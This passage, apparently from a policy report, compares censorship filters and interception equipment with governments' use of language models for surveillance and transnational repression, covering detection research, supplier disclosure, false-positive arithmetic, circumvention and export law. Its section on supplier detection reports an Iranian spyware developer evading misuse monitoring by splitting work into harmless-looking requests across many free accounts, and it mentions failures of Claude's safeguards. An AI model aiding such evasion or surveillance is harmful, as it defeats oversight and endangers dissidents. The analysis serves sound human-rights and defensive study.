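If suppliers can't reliably pick out the police among their users, they could withhold models from whole countries. The best-known argument against blocking general-purpose technology comes from the American media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who first presented it at a technology conference in San Diego (Zuckerman, 2008, *The Cute Cat Theory Talk at ETech*).

Zuckerman (2013), in *Cute Cats to the Rescue?*, recalls telling an audience to spend less time inventing secret ways for dissidents to blog. He argued that tools for sharing cat pictures often serve activists better than tools designed for them. Most people go online for entertainment and have little interest in politics. If a government blocks a website that only activists use, only they will complain, but blocking one that millions use for cat pictures angers people who had never thought about censorship and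 gives them a reason to learn how to get around it.

China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014 had this effect, and fear of a similar reaction may explain why Syria blocked only individual Facebook pages in 2011.

Language models are also cute cat technology, since the same product that wrote briefings on Uyghur activists helps people with homework and job applications. But when a foreign supplier withholds it, ordinary users have little reason to blame their own government and no way to put pressure on the supplier. They may also not miss it for long. RTÉ reports that the absence of ChatGPT and other American products spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. China had done the same with social networks, giving people a place for everyday posts on domestic sites that its censors could control. Zuckerman's argument is much weaker where good substitutes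 exist, and open-weight models are now a substitute almost anywhere.

The argument did better in a case where the US government did the withholding. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, over fears about hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 15 June more than 300 cybersecurity leaders, including Americans who used the models to defend networks, had signed an open letter demanding that the government reverse the order.

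The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The outcry may have contributed, but Anthropic had also spent those weeks working with officials to meet their concerns. The restrictions had begun to loosen on 26 June, when the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. A supplier can check organisations far more easily than it can check the passports of millions of individual users.

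Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, and Syria could not easily block Facebook for dissidents alone, because in each case both groups used the same service. Zuckerman advised activists to hide among ordinary users sharing pictures of cats. A police officer who wants a news article translated can hide among the ordinary users of a hosted model in the same way. The supplier could close that officer's account without affecting anyone else, but it would first have to work out who the officer is.

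## Can outsiders detect language-model surveillance as they detected filtering?

Outside researchers found commercial filters in dozens of countries, usually without help from the companies that made them. They could do this because a filter changes which pages people can open, and a volunteer on the network can test that. When the police run a language model over posts they have already copied, the people who wrote the posts see no change that a volunteer could test.

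### How researchers found filters

The simplest way to detect filtering is to request the same pages from two places. *A Method for Identifying and Confirming the Use of URL Filtering Products* (Dalek, Haselton and colleagues, 2013) described one such test. A volunteer inside the country ran a program that tried to open a list of addresses, while a server at the University of Toronto, where nobody blocked such content, tried the same list. Part of the list was the same everywhere, and regional experts wrote the rest for each country. *Characterizing Web Censorship Worldwide* (Gill, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues) reanalysed five years of these tests from 77 countries and found blocking that earlier analysts had missed.

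A comparison like this can show that a page opens in Toronto but not in Sana'a. However, it can't identify the product responsible, and it misses any blocked page that isn't on the list. It also needs volunteers, and the researchers thought testing in Cuba or North Korea would be too risky for the volunteers.

The notice that a blocked user sees sometimes identifies the filtering product, as SmartFilter's logo did in Saudi Arabia. For the 2018 Netsweeper report, Dalek and colleagues searched the results of two volunteer testing projects, OONI and ICLab, for the distinctive form of Netsweeper's notices. But according to Lantern's summary of a 2014 paper by Jones and colleagues, only 7 of 36 groups of similar notices contained anything that named a product. *Measuring the Deployment of Network Censorship* (2020) identified 70 groups that each pointed to a particular vendor or to whoever was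 running the filter. When a filter lets the connection time out, there is no notice to examine.

Researchers can also look for the filtering devices without help from anyone inside the country. In 2013 Dalek and colleagues searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for words such as "proxysg" and for the address of Netsweeper's control panel. They then ran a second program on each result to check what it was. For the 2018 report, Citizen Lab scanned every address on the internet. One identifying sign was the text ".netsw" in a device's description.

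As with the PacketShaper in Lebanon, a match doesn't prove that anyone is censoring. The 2013 search also found Netsweeper on school networks in Oklahoma and Blue Coat devices at the American providers Comcast and Sprint. It missed any device that an administrator had hidden from the public internet, so it mostly found carelessly configured ones.

### Confirming which product did the blocking

One clever test used the vendors' databases. Filter makers let the public suggest categories for websites, which helps them keep up with the web. As in Citizen Lab's Syrian experiment, the researchers set up proxy sites on new domains, this time ten, with names such as starwasher.info. After checking that all ten opened through Etisalat in the UAE, they submitted five to the makers of SmartFilter. Within a few days Etisalat was blocking those five. An unrelated filter that blocked five of the ten at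 random would have had a 1 in 252 chance of choosing the same five.

The researchers had to adjust the test for each country. Saudi Arabia didn't block SmartFilter's proxy category, so they put a pornographic image on their test sites instead and had the volunteers open a harmless file on the same sites. Netsweeper put newly visited sites in a queue for categorisation, so checking that a site was open could get it blocked. In Yemen the filter sometimes seemed to go offline. Earlier research there had found that Websense stopped filtering whenever more people were online than the provider had licences for.

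Netsweeper also ran a website with a test page for each of 66 categories, so that customers could check their settings. Anyone on a customer's network could use the test pages unless the customer had disabled them. In January 2013 the test pages showed that YemenNet was blocking five categories, including pornography and "search keywords".

Seven of the ten submission tests confirmed that the product was in use, but the other three didn't prove its absence. For example, Etisalat had Blue Coat devices but blocked none of the sites submitted to Blue Coat, probably because it was running SmartFilter's software on Blue Coat's machines. The method also can't detect a filter whose operators ignore the vendor's categories and write their own rules, as Syria's did.

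Filtering vendors could make detection harder. Some removed their logos from block pages, and they could also have removed their names from the technical headers that scans rely on. Rejecting the researchers' submissions would have been more difficult, because they could send them through Tor and from new email addresses. A vendor that stopped taking submissions from the public altogether would have hurt its own database.

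In January 2016 Netsweeper sued Citizen Lab's director, Ronald Deibert, and the University of Toronto for $3.5 million over a report on Yemen, then dropped the case that April. In 2018 it told Dalek and colleagues that it "cannot prevent an end-user from manually overriding its software". This was a strange defence, because the researchers had found customers using categories that Netsweeper itself supplied.

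### Why a language model leaves less to find

None of these tests works on a model that reads text the police already have. The post stays online and its author sees no notice. If a supplier hosts the model, the police connect to it like any other customer. If the police run it themselves, the machine may not be connected to the internet. A scan might find a model that an administrator had left exposed, but it would show only that someone was running a model, not what they were using it to read.

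Researchers could try a version of the submission test by creating an account for a fictional activist and waiting for a reaction. But the surveillance first produces a report for an officer, who may not act on it for months. If someone opened a link posted only by that account, the researchers would know that someone had seen the post, but not whether a language model had analysed it. A convincing fake account could also bring real people under suspicion.

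The comparison is a little unfair, because the older methods detected blocking, not surveillance. A volunteer in Syria could show that a proxy had refused a page, but not that it had recorded the request. Researchers learned what the logs contained only because Telecomix released them. A volunteer also could not detect a wiretap inside a phone company.

Filters and interception systems usually involved equipment that someone had to ship. Trade records revealed Sandvine's deliveries to Pakistan, for example. Downloading a model leaves no customs record, and a subscription to a hosted model looks like thousands of others.

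Outsiders can still detect some uses of language models. If a censor uses AI to delete posts, researchers can count the deletions, as King and colleagues did when human censors did the deleting. Targets can save the messages a recruiter sends them, and a security researcher can take apart a malicious browser extension. What happens between collecting someone's posts and acting on them is hard to observe, and that is where a language model adds most.

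### The evidence that remains

For that stage, outsiders depend mostly on documents and on what suppliers choose to publish.

| Source | Main strength | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier threat reports | The supplier can read the user's requests and the model's answers | They cover only the supplier's own accounts, and only the cases it selects |
| Leaked files | Insiders wrote them for each other or for customers, without expecting publication | They come from whichever organisation had a leak, and sales material exaggerates |
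| Procurement notices | They name the buyer and what it wanted | They over-represent governments that publish their tenders |
| Court records | Courts can question witnesses and order people to hand over documents | They cover only the victims who manage to bring a case |
| Forensic examination of devices | It can show that spyware was on a particular person's phone | It covers people who suspect something and can reach a laboratory |

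Of these, only the supplier's records can routinely show what someone asked a model to do. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 is therefore more detailed than anything outsiders could learn about how a government used its filter. But much of the recent discussion relies on this one report. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) covered its findings on the day it came out, and every case that Pundyk and colleagues analyse comes from it, so neither independently confirms the findings.

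Anthropic also benefits from reporting that it caught Chinese and Iranian security services, because this makes the company look vigilant and supports its policy of keeping its models out of those countries. It would gain much less from exposing a large government customer. The report admits some embarrassing failures of Claude's safeguards, which makes it more credible, but readers can't tell what Anthropic left out.

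Outsiders can check parts of Anthropic's account. Anthropic published technical indicators that other security researchers can look for, including traces that the Iranian spyware leaves on a computer. The S2T case has the best outside support, because Anthropic's findings closely matched the leaked S2T brochure.

Researchers could often check documents about internet filters by measuring networks. In 2016 a Bahraini government tender indicated that Netsweeper had won a contract for a national filter. Citizen Lab then found Netsweeper's devices on the networks of nine Bahraini providers, and tests on one of them showed that it was blocking opposition and human rights websites. Researchers who find a Chinese tender for a language model to analyse public opinion have no similar way to find out whether the police use the model.

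Suppliers' reports don't include surveillance that runs entirely on local models. Mali's platform and the Chinese police's experiments with DeepSeek became known only because someone involved also used Claude or ChatGPT. A more careful security service would have left no record with Anthropic or OpenAI. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how common this surveillance is. That number could even fall as open-weight models improve and more security services stop using hosted ones.

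Forensic evidence is strongest on how a government got the data. In written testimony to a Canadian House of Commons committee, Deibert (2026) described how phone examinations revealed Pegasus spyware on devices belonging to relatives and associates of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* describes a similar examination of Carine Kanimba's phone, made while Kanimba's father was in prison in Rwanda. It indicated that spyware had probably been active during Kanimba's meetings with European officials about his release. Examining a phone can reveal the program that copied someone's messages, but not whether a language model later summarised them on another computer.

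Few cases reach a court. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) attributes this to the immunity of foreign governments, the limits of national jurisdiction and geopolitical interests. Many targets never report anything. The Human Rights Foundation's *Protecting EU-based youth activists and diaspora communities from China's transnational repression* drew on workshops in Europe. Participants consistently described being targeted or fearing it, but few had made a formal report. Harrison and Wisniak point out that reporting can itself be dangerous.

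### What suppliers could disclose

Since suppliers have the best evidence, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen want them to share more of it. They argue that AI companies should treat transnational repression as a separate threat from domestic surveillance and influence operations. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, they base this on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which require companies to address human rights harms they are involved in.

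The first proposal is standardised disclosure. The researchers praise the detail in Anthropic's report but think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be encountering similar operations. OpenAI has published cases too, but each company decides what to count and describe. A common format would at least let outsiders compare cases across companies.

The second proposal is to warn the people targeted. Google and Apple already notify users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. This is harder for an AI company because the dissident in a dossier may never have used its products. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand. For example, Anthropic could have told Uyghur groups, without naming any individual, that someone was offering Syrians money for information about Uyghur fighters.

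The third is to preserve evidence. Digital repression has sometimes led to physical harm, and some of those cases have produced lawsuits and criminal investigations. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* calls for companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including the data they used to attribute it. Such records could matter a great deal in a slow case like the one against Amesys. The paper acknowledges that what a company should keep depends on local law and is still in dispute.

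They also suggest a better way for suppliers to find these users than searching for obvious words about repression. A supplier could look for a single customer who combines social media monitoring, geolocation, inferences about political opinions and profiles of people's weaknesses. This should flag fewer journalists, who rarely need such profiles. But users can split up their work, as the Iranian spyware developer did by breaking projects into harmless-looking requests and spreading them over free accounts in 16 separate organisations. A supplier would first have to connect the accounts.

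### Objections and the companies' response

Preserving evidence creates a privacy problem. The records worth keeping include the dossiers, which list the birth dates, relatives and contacts of people who never agreed to let an AI company hold this information. A hacker or a hostile court could obtain the records. Companies could reduce the risk by encrypting them and keeping only those from confirmed cases. Removing the targets' names would also reduce the risk, but it would make the records less useful to a target who later wants to sue.

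A warning can also alert the people doing the spying, especially if they have informers in the community. This is a good reason to delay a warning during an investigation, but a weaker one after the supplier has banned the accounts, since the spies already know from the ban that they were detected. Publishing the details of how a supplier caught someone is riskier, because other users can learn to avoid the same mistakes.

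Suppliers could also blame the wrong government, since they usually have to infer who a user worked for. A warning could describe the methods without naming the suspected sponsor, but people may then find it harder to judge the danger they face.

Vague warnings may also do harm. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, people affected by digital repression described fear and isolation, and some censored themselves or gave up activism. A warning that a government may be reading everything could have the same effect, and would be more useful if it came with practical advice and someone to contact. Freedom House recommends that law enforcement agencies build trust with affected communities and show them how to document harassment.

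Disclosing misuse to governments rather than the public could backfire in some countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Chinese rules require AI providers to report illegal content or misuse to the authorities. If a Chinese company decided that a police bureau was misusing its model against dissidents, it would have to report the misuse to the same state that runs the bureau.

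The anoni.net summary found no public response to the proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI as of 8 November 2026. Anthropic already does some of what the researchers want. In its 10 September report, it said it shared information with industry partners and authorities where appropriate, but its list of responses doesn't include warning the targets. The report came out at least six weeks after Anthropic disrupted the last of the surveillance operations and about eight months after it disrupted the earliest. By then a warning would have come too late for many of the events the users had asked about.

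## How far do errors, distorted data and evasion limit each technology?

Commercial filters blocked many websites that no government had asked them to block. In October 2013, people in Saudi Arabia could not open the websites of a Lutheran church in Michigan, the Tucson Jazz Institute or the Salvation Army in Houston, because SmartFilter's database listed all three as pornography. Most users in the UAE had the same problem. Citizen Lab's *Smartfilter* (2013) reports more than 100 such mistakes, found by testing only a small part of the web.

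SmartFilter probably blocked some sites because of their addresses. It blocked the Gilbert and Sullivan society of Scunthorpe, an English town whose name contains an obscenity. It also blocked a Wyoming hunting and fishing group whose address, BigHornBasinSFW.org, contains "nsfw", internet shorthand for material unsuitable for work. Citizen Lab checked the history of six harmless sites with suggestive names and found that three had hosted adult content under earlier owners. For most of the wrongly blocked sites, it could find no reason for the block. McAfee, which by then owned SmartFilter, usually sent database changes to all its customers within a day, so one bad entry could block a site in two countries.

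The other filters had similar faults. Citizen Lab's *Blue Coat Errors* (2014) lists a nursery school and a Freemasons' lodge in East Africa among the sites that Blue Coat classified as pornography. Dalek and colleagues found that Netsweeper installations in the UAE and Kuwait had put the World Health Organization's website, including a page on bird flu, in the same category. Other installations classified the World Jewish Congress's website as a web proxy. Netsweeper's software may not have caused all of these errors, since an operator could have entered some by hand. An earlier decision to classify all of the blogging platform Tumblr as pornography led to it being blocked in Kuwait, Qatar, the UAE and Yemen.

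None of this gives an overall error rate for SmartFilter, Blue Coat or Netsweeper. The closest measurement is older and covers other products. *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* (Haselton, 2000) tested five filters, including AOL's parental controls, on 1,000 .com domains. Depending on the filter, 20% to 80% of the sites blocked as pornography were not pornographic. These percentages cover only blocked sites. A filter can be wrong about most of what it blocks and still allow nearly every harmless site, because harmless sites are so much more common.

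Wrongly blocking a page usually deprives the reader of some information, but police who treat a blocked request as suspicious can do much more harm. In the Syrian logs, some of the people who seemed most determined to reach banned sites were running software that kept retrying. Chaabane and colleagues found that on 3 August 2011, a day of protests, 9% of the requests to Skype's servers during a peak in blocking came from attempts to update the program.

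### Finding 1,000 organisers among 10 million people

Suppose the police use a language model to read the posts of 10 million people and find the 1,000 who are organising protests. The model catches 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be a good result for such a vague task. The table shows the results of this check alone, and the results if the police then run a second check on everyone flagged.

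| | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Organisers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 | 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 | 0.9% |
| A second, independent check of equal quality | 950 × 0.95 = about 903 | 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000 | 47% |
| A second check that repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 950 × 0.95 = about 903 | 99,990 × 0.30 = 29,997 | 2.9% |

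After one check, more than 99 of every 100 people on the list have not organised anything. A second check greatly reduces their number if its errors are independent of the first check's, but the police then miss about 98 organisers instead of 50.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use a similar example to argue that AI can't deliver a perfect police state. Any system that works with probabilities needs a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold flags innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma and write that no amount of processing power can remove it.

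They are right that a government always has to choose between the two kinds of error, but they overstate how much the arithmetic protects people. A better model could wrongly flag fewer than 1% of people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, a single check would flag 950 organisers and about 1,000 others, which is as good as the result of the two independent checks. Police can also set a strict threshold and accept that they will miss some people. With such a threshold, Lermen and colleagues' system for matching accounts to names still found 45% of the people.

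Even the bad list would be useful to the police. It narrows 10 million people to about 101,000, of whom one in 106 is an organiser, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole population. An officer who questioned five people a day would need about 20,000 working days to get through the list, so 80 officers could do it in roughly a year. Most of the interviews would be pointless, but a country of 10 million could find 80 officers. Those officers would also have to obey, and Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance still depends on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or refuse orders.

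### Would a second check be independent?

The 47% figure assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, which is doubtful. A journalist who posts about protests every day looks like an organiser to any model that reads those posts. Phone location data would be a more independent source, but it would also place the journalist at the protests. If police run a second language model on the same posts, it may misread the same jokes as the first.

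Filters provide some evidence that rival products share errors. Citizen Lab counted eight harmless sites that both SmartFilter and Blue Coat had listed as pornography, including a Jewish school in New Jersey and a youth orchestra with Israeli, Palestinian and Arab musicians. The published lists share at least ten sites, because a computer repair site and a Spanish-language art gallery also appear on both. Each list has roughly 150 sites, so even eight shared sites make up about 5% of either list. Citizen Lab thought that each product's overall error rate for harmless sites was far lower, so chance can't easily explain the overlap. Citizen Lab could not find what the shared sites had in common.

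The 30% in the table is only an illustration, since language models may share more or fewer mistakes than filters did. But it shows how quickly shared mistakes remove the benefit of using a second system. A police chief might reasonably feel confident about a name that both systems flagged, even though 97 of every 100 such people in this example are innocent.

### Does a government mind the false alarms?

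A government that mainly wants people to be afraid may tolerate many mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe AI sees everything censor themselves even in much that the state couldn't actually monitor. A wrongly flagged student who gets a visit from the police will tell friends, who may then stop posting.

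But fear of punishment changes people's behaviour only if they think behaving well will keep them safe. If the police question obedient people about as often as rebellious ones, people gain little by obeying. Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make obvious errors.

The main example is China's Health Code, the app that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. It sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions.

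This is weak evidence about false positives. The Henan officials apparently knew whom they were targeting, so that case was an abuse of the system rather than an error. People also had much bigger reasons to be angry after nearly three years of lockdowns. The example does show that a government can lose control of public anger even when it has detailed data on individuals.

Iran is a harder case for the view that surveillance failures weaken governments. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women without the compulsory head covering, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions of people, undeterred by the cameras, joined protests across all 31 provinces. But the government survived by shooting protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

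No one has good data on how many false alarms a government will accept. The number probably depends on what happens to the people flagged. A government can put 100,000 people on a watch list without most of them ever knowing, whereas arresting 100,000 people would be hard to hide.

### Does repression spoil its own data?

People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a repressive government's data may give a false picture of what they think. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace applied this idea to AI in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2022, in reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that machine learning could turn a dictatorship's concentration of information into an advantage. They argued that officials whose careers depend on statistics will falsify them, and that a society without open criticism has few ways to correct the resulting errors. In *Fully automated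 data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell admitted that these were "plausibility claims".

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a closely related claim. According to Farrell, Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity, and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as existing censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger in a crisis, when people started saying what they had kept to themselves. In a later abstract, for *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang repeats these findings and calls the cause the "authoritarian data problem".

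The censors' best source of training data was Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China blocks and where people wrote more freely. Adding these posts improved the model's accuracy significantly, while adding more censored posts barely helped.

An earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), shows how censored text affects what software learns. It compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a set of numbers based on the words that appear near it. One set was trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that follows the censorship rules, and the other on Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets linked concepts such as democracy and collective action to very different adjectives. A classifier built on the Baidu Baike embeddings would start with associations shaped by censorship.

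In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Law (2026) is more doubtful than Farrell that foreign data can help a censor. He notes that Weibo users write in puns and code words that rarely appear on Western sites, and cites research finding that imported data did not make up for the distortion. Both accounts can be right if the Twitter posts helped a lot but did not fully correct the distortion.

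Censors can also catch up with new language after a short delay. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about "150 years old" spread on Chinese sites before the censors suppressed them. Law describes a user who joked about immortality in a private message to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague.

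### Models trained on the world's text

Yang's argument applies less well to general-purpose language models. Developers train these models on text from many countries, which already includes the kind of uncensored writing that Yang had to add from Twitter. Chinese developers may leave some of it out, and Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the training data of DeepSeek and Qwen are opaque. But a model that refuses to discuss a banned protest may still be able to identify posts about it.

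A language model also needs fewer examples to recognise a new code word. Older classifiers learn one from many labelled posts, whereas an officer can tell a language model that a blank sheet of paper now stands for protest. Somebody has to notice the new symbol first, and Carpenter and colleagues found that models still miss many code words. The delay between a symbol's appearance and its detection should still be shorter than it was for the systems Yang studied.

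Better training can't recover opinions that people never express. If a factory worker in Chengdu posts only about football, the posts contain no evidence of what the worker thinks about the government. A language model may still produce a prediction, but it would be little better than a stereotype. This part of the argument still holds, and it matters most to a government that wants to know how angry the public is before a crisis.

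False reports from officials also persist. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local police to hide alerts when their superiors want calm and exaggerate them when their superiors want vigilance. Language models could make this easier, since an official could have a false report of a quiet province written in seconds. A commenter on Farrell's post argued that the Communist Party has held power since 1949 using informers and reports from local officials, so it may not need especially good data. That is a fair objection to predictions of collapse, but a government that survives can still make bad decisions because of poor information.

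### Exiles who speak openly

Distorted data gives exiled dissidents little protection. Many publish under their own names because they want people to know what they think. Police don't need a model to infer Li Ying's opinion of the Chinese government, but they do want to know who sends material to his "Teacher Li" account, where the next march starts and which relatives are still in China.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming the identity of a known suspect than at finding unknown ones among millions of people. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a solo demonstration. Checking known suspects also produces fewer false positives. If the police already have a list of 500 exiles, a model that is wrong 1% of the time makes about five mistakes, and an officer can check them.

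Yang's results suggest that exiles' open writing may help to train systems that censor people at home. Yang (2023) argues in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that the exchange of data favours autocracies, which gain valuable data from democracies, while democracies take in data distorted by repression. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly instead of using the puns common in China, so that the government can't collect examples of coded speech. This may protect a few code words. But plain criticism, which exiles could withhold only by falling silent, is also useful training data because it contains the political language that people avoid on Chinese sites.

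### Getting around a filter and hiding from a reader

A working VPN gives the reader access to every page a filter blocks, but it is hard to keep one working. Dalek and colleagues note that equipment using deep packet inspection can block many VPNs. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) cites a 2012 paper on how the Great Firewall blocked Tor and a 2023 paper on how it detects fully encrypted traffic. Website owners can help readers reach a blocked site by changing its IP address or moving it to a large hosting service, which a government can't easily block because many businesses use it.

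Ordinary web encryption has also weakened filters, even for people who do nothing to evade them. Dalek and colleagues found that filters in several countries had rules against the pages of particular Twitter accounts. Users could open the pages anyway, because their browsers connected by HTTPS, which hid from the filter which page they were requesting. The filters in the UAE and Bahrain classed Google searches for "gay" and "lesbian" as pornography, but because of HTTPS, most people would never have seen the block. To stop these users, the censor would have had to block all of Twitter or Google.

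A VPN lets people read pages that a filter blocked earlier, but no comparable tool withdraws text that is already public. Even if a VPN hides where a dissident connects from, the police can read the post on the website like anyone else. Deleting the post helps only if nobody has copied it, and being more careful in future doesn't make old posts private. Language models make this worse because the police can use them to go through old posts with little effort.

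End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipients read a message, remains the best protection for new conversations. WeChat doesn't offer it, so moving the joke about immortality from a public post to a private WeChat message would not have protected it. Encryption can't keep out an informer or protect the messages on an unlocked phone. The operation against Uyghurs in Syria, for example, obtained messages from encrypted WhatsApp groups. A chat between two people who trust each other is therefore much safer than a group of several hundred.

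Lermen and colleagues' test on film comments showed that people who post less are harder to identify. A dissident who starts a new account and never mentions work, home or family should be harder to identify for the same reason. But an activist who posts once a month, though safer, reaches fewer people, and the government gets some of the silence it wanted without having to arrest anyone.

Disguising one's writing style seems to help less. The rewriting that Desai and colleagues tested cut a model's success at identifying Reddit users by about two-fifths, which is useful but not enough to rely on. Rewriting changes the style but leaves most of the content, so a comment about a particular hospital's night shift still points to the people who work there. Removing such details is more promising, but after a commercial tool tried this, GPT-4 could still infer many users' locations.

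Some evasion happens off the internet. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists wore make-up designed to confuse face recognition. People can also leave their phones at home. These methods protect someone at one event but don't hide the message that invited others to it.

### Activists with their own AI agents

Activists can also use AI themselves. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, Gladstein (2026) describes how the Human Rights Foundation, where he works, changed its approach. Until late January 2026, its AI programme mainly investigated how dictators used AI, though it also funded people building open-source tools for activists. Then OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent, became popular. Users can choose which model it runs on and ask it to write software, prepare financial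 reports or contact people for them.

The foundation set up an "Agent Camp" to teach activists to use these agents. Gladstein writes that activists can now create complex programs in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. These are an advocate's estimates rather than measurements, but it is plausible that agents save time and money. One consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance system, and a small human rights group could use the same help to build a database of detentions.

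An agent capable of contacting people and organising events for an activist is also a new target, because it needs access to the activist's messages and address book. Anyone who seizes the computer may get all of this at once. If the agent uses a hosted model, much of the information also goes to a company's servers. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that this endangers people living under repressive governments, and that a supplier can suddenly change its prices or withdraw access.

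Gladstein hopes to solve the second problem with local models. By May 2026, a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone. A model that small won't match the best hosted ones, but the activist's documents stay on the phone.

A language model on a phone could also help an activist check a post before publishing it. The activist could ask the model to guess the author's age, job and city, then remove the details that gave them away. This would catch careless mistakes, but the larger model that the police use might still guess correctly where the phone's model failed.

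## Do laws written for filters and interception equipment reach language models?

Laws written for filters and interception equipment mostly don't reach language models. Export-control lists cover equipment built for surveillance, which leaves out general-purpose language models and web filters made for schools. The lists do cover many finished surveillance systems, but only when they cross a border. The consultant who built Mali's Lakana 360 probably worked in the customer's own capital, in which case the finished system never crossed one.

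In the table, a "finished system" is a product such as Lakana 360 or Geedge's firewall, whatever models it contains.

| Law | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar and EU control lists | No | No | Yes, if it has the listed functions and someone exports it |
| EU catch-all rule (2021) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Yes, if the exporter knows of the planned abuse or a regulator steps in |
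| US rule on model weights (2025, withdrawn) | Covered sending the weights abroad, not using the model | Exempt | No |
| US trade embargoes | Yes, in an embargoed country | Hardly, once the files are public | Yes |
| US suits for aiding foreign abuses, under two human rights statutes | No, since June 2026 | No, since June 2026 | No, since June 2026 |
| French criminal law | Untested | Untested | Possibly, but no trial yet |
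| EU AI Act | Not for use outside the EU | Not for use outside the EU | Not for export |

### The 2013 entry on network surveillance

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 governments on which weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses) should need an export licence. Gaddafi's use of interception tools in Libya led to controls on telecommunications interception systems in 2012, according to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). In 2013 the members added systems for monitoring internet networks and tools for breaking into devices.

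The entry on internet networks is narrow because a product must have all of the following features to fall under it. The product must work on a large carrier's network, such as a national backbone, and extract and index the traffic. It must also be able to search by "hard selectors", which are details tied to a person, such as a name or phone number, and to map that person's contacts.

Syria's Blue Coat proxies inspected and logged a national network's traffic but did not map anyone's contacts. On a plain reading, the entry would not have covered the proxies even if it had existed in 2011. It describes something much closer to what Amesys sold to Libya.

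The entry also leaves out social networks and search engines, because it applies only to systems that take their data from an internet provider's core network. It therefore doesn't cover a language model by itself, or software that reads public posts, like the software the Belarusian police used to find the flash mobs. If a company built a model into a network surveillance system, the licence requirement would apply to the whole system, of which the model would be only one part.

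China doesn't belong to the arrangement, so the entry places no duty on Geedge, even though its Cyber Narrator fits the description well. The arrangement isn't legally binding even on members. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) points out that each government decides whether and how to enforce it, and concludes that the 2013 change did little to restrict sales.

### What the EU counts as a cyber-surveillance item

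The EU made the Wassenaar list binding law and went further in 2021. Its revised Dual-Use Regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as products "specially designed" for watching people secretly, whether by gathering data from computer and telecommunications systems or by analysing it. The definition therefore includes the analysis stage, where language models are most useful.

The difficulty is the phrase "specially designed". The Council of the European Union interprets it to mean that the developers designed the product mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Products for billing, marketing or network security don't qualify. Under the guidelines, for example, equipment that monitors users' traffic isn't a cyber-surveillance item even though someone could use it for surveillance, and a commercial web filter comes close to fitting that description.

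Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek fail the same test because their developers built them for general use. A model built to monitor Uyghur speech for the police would probably pass, but the known projects of this kind are in China.

The guidelines are more helpful on finished systems. Under them, a street camera isn't a cyber-surveillance item, but a system combining cameras with AI could be. A European company that built a language model into a product for profiling dissidents could therefore need a licence for the product, even though anyone can export the model.

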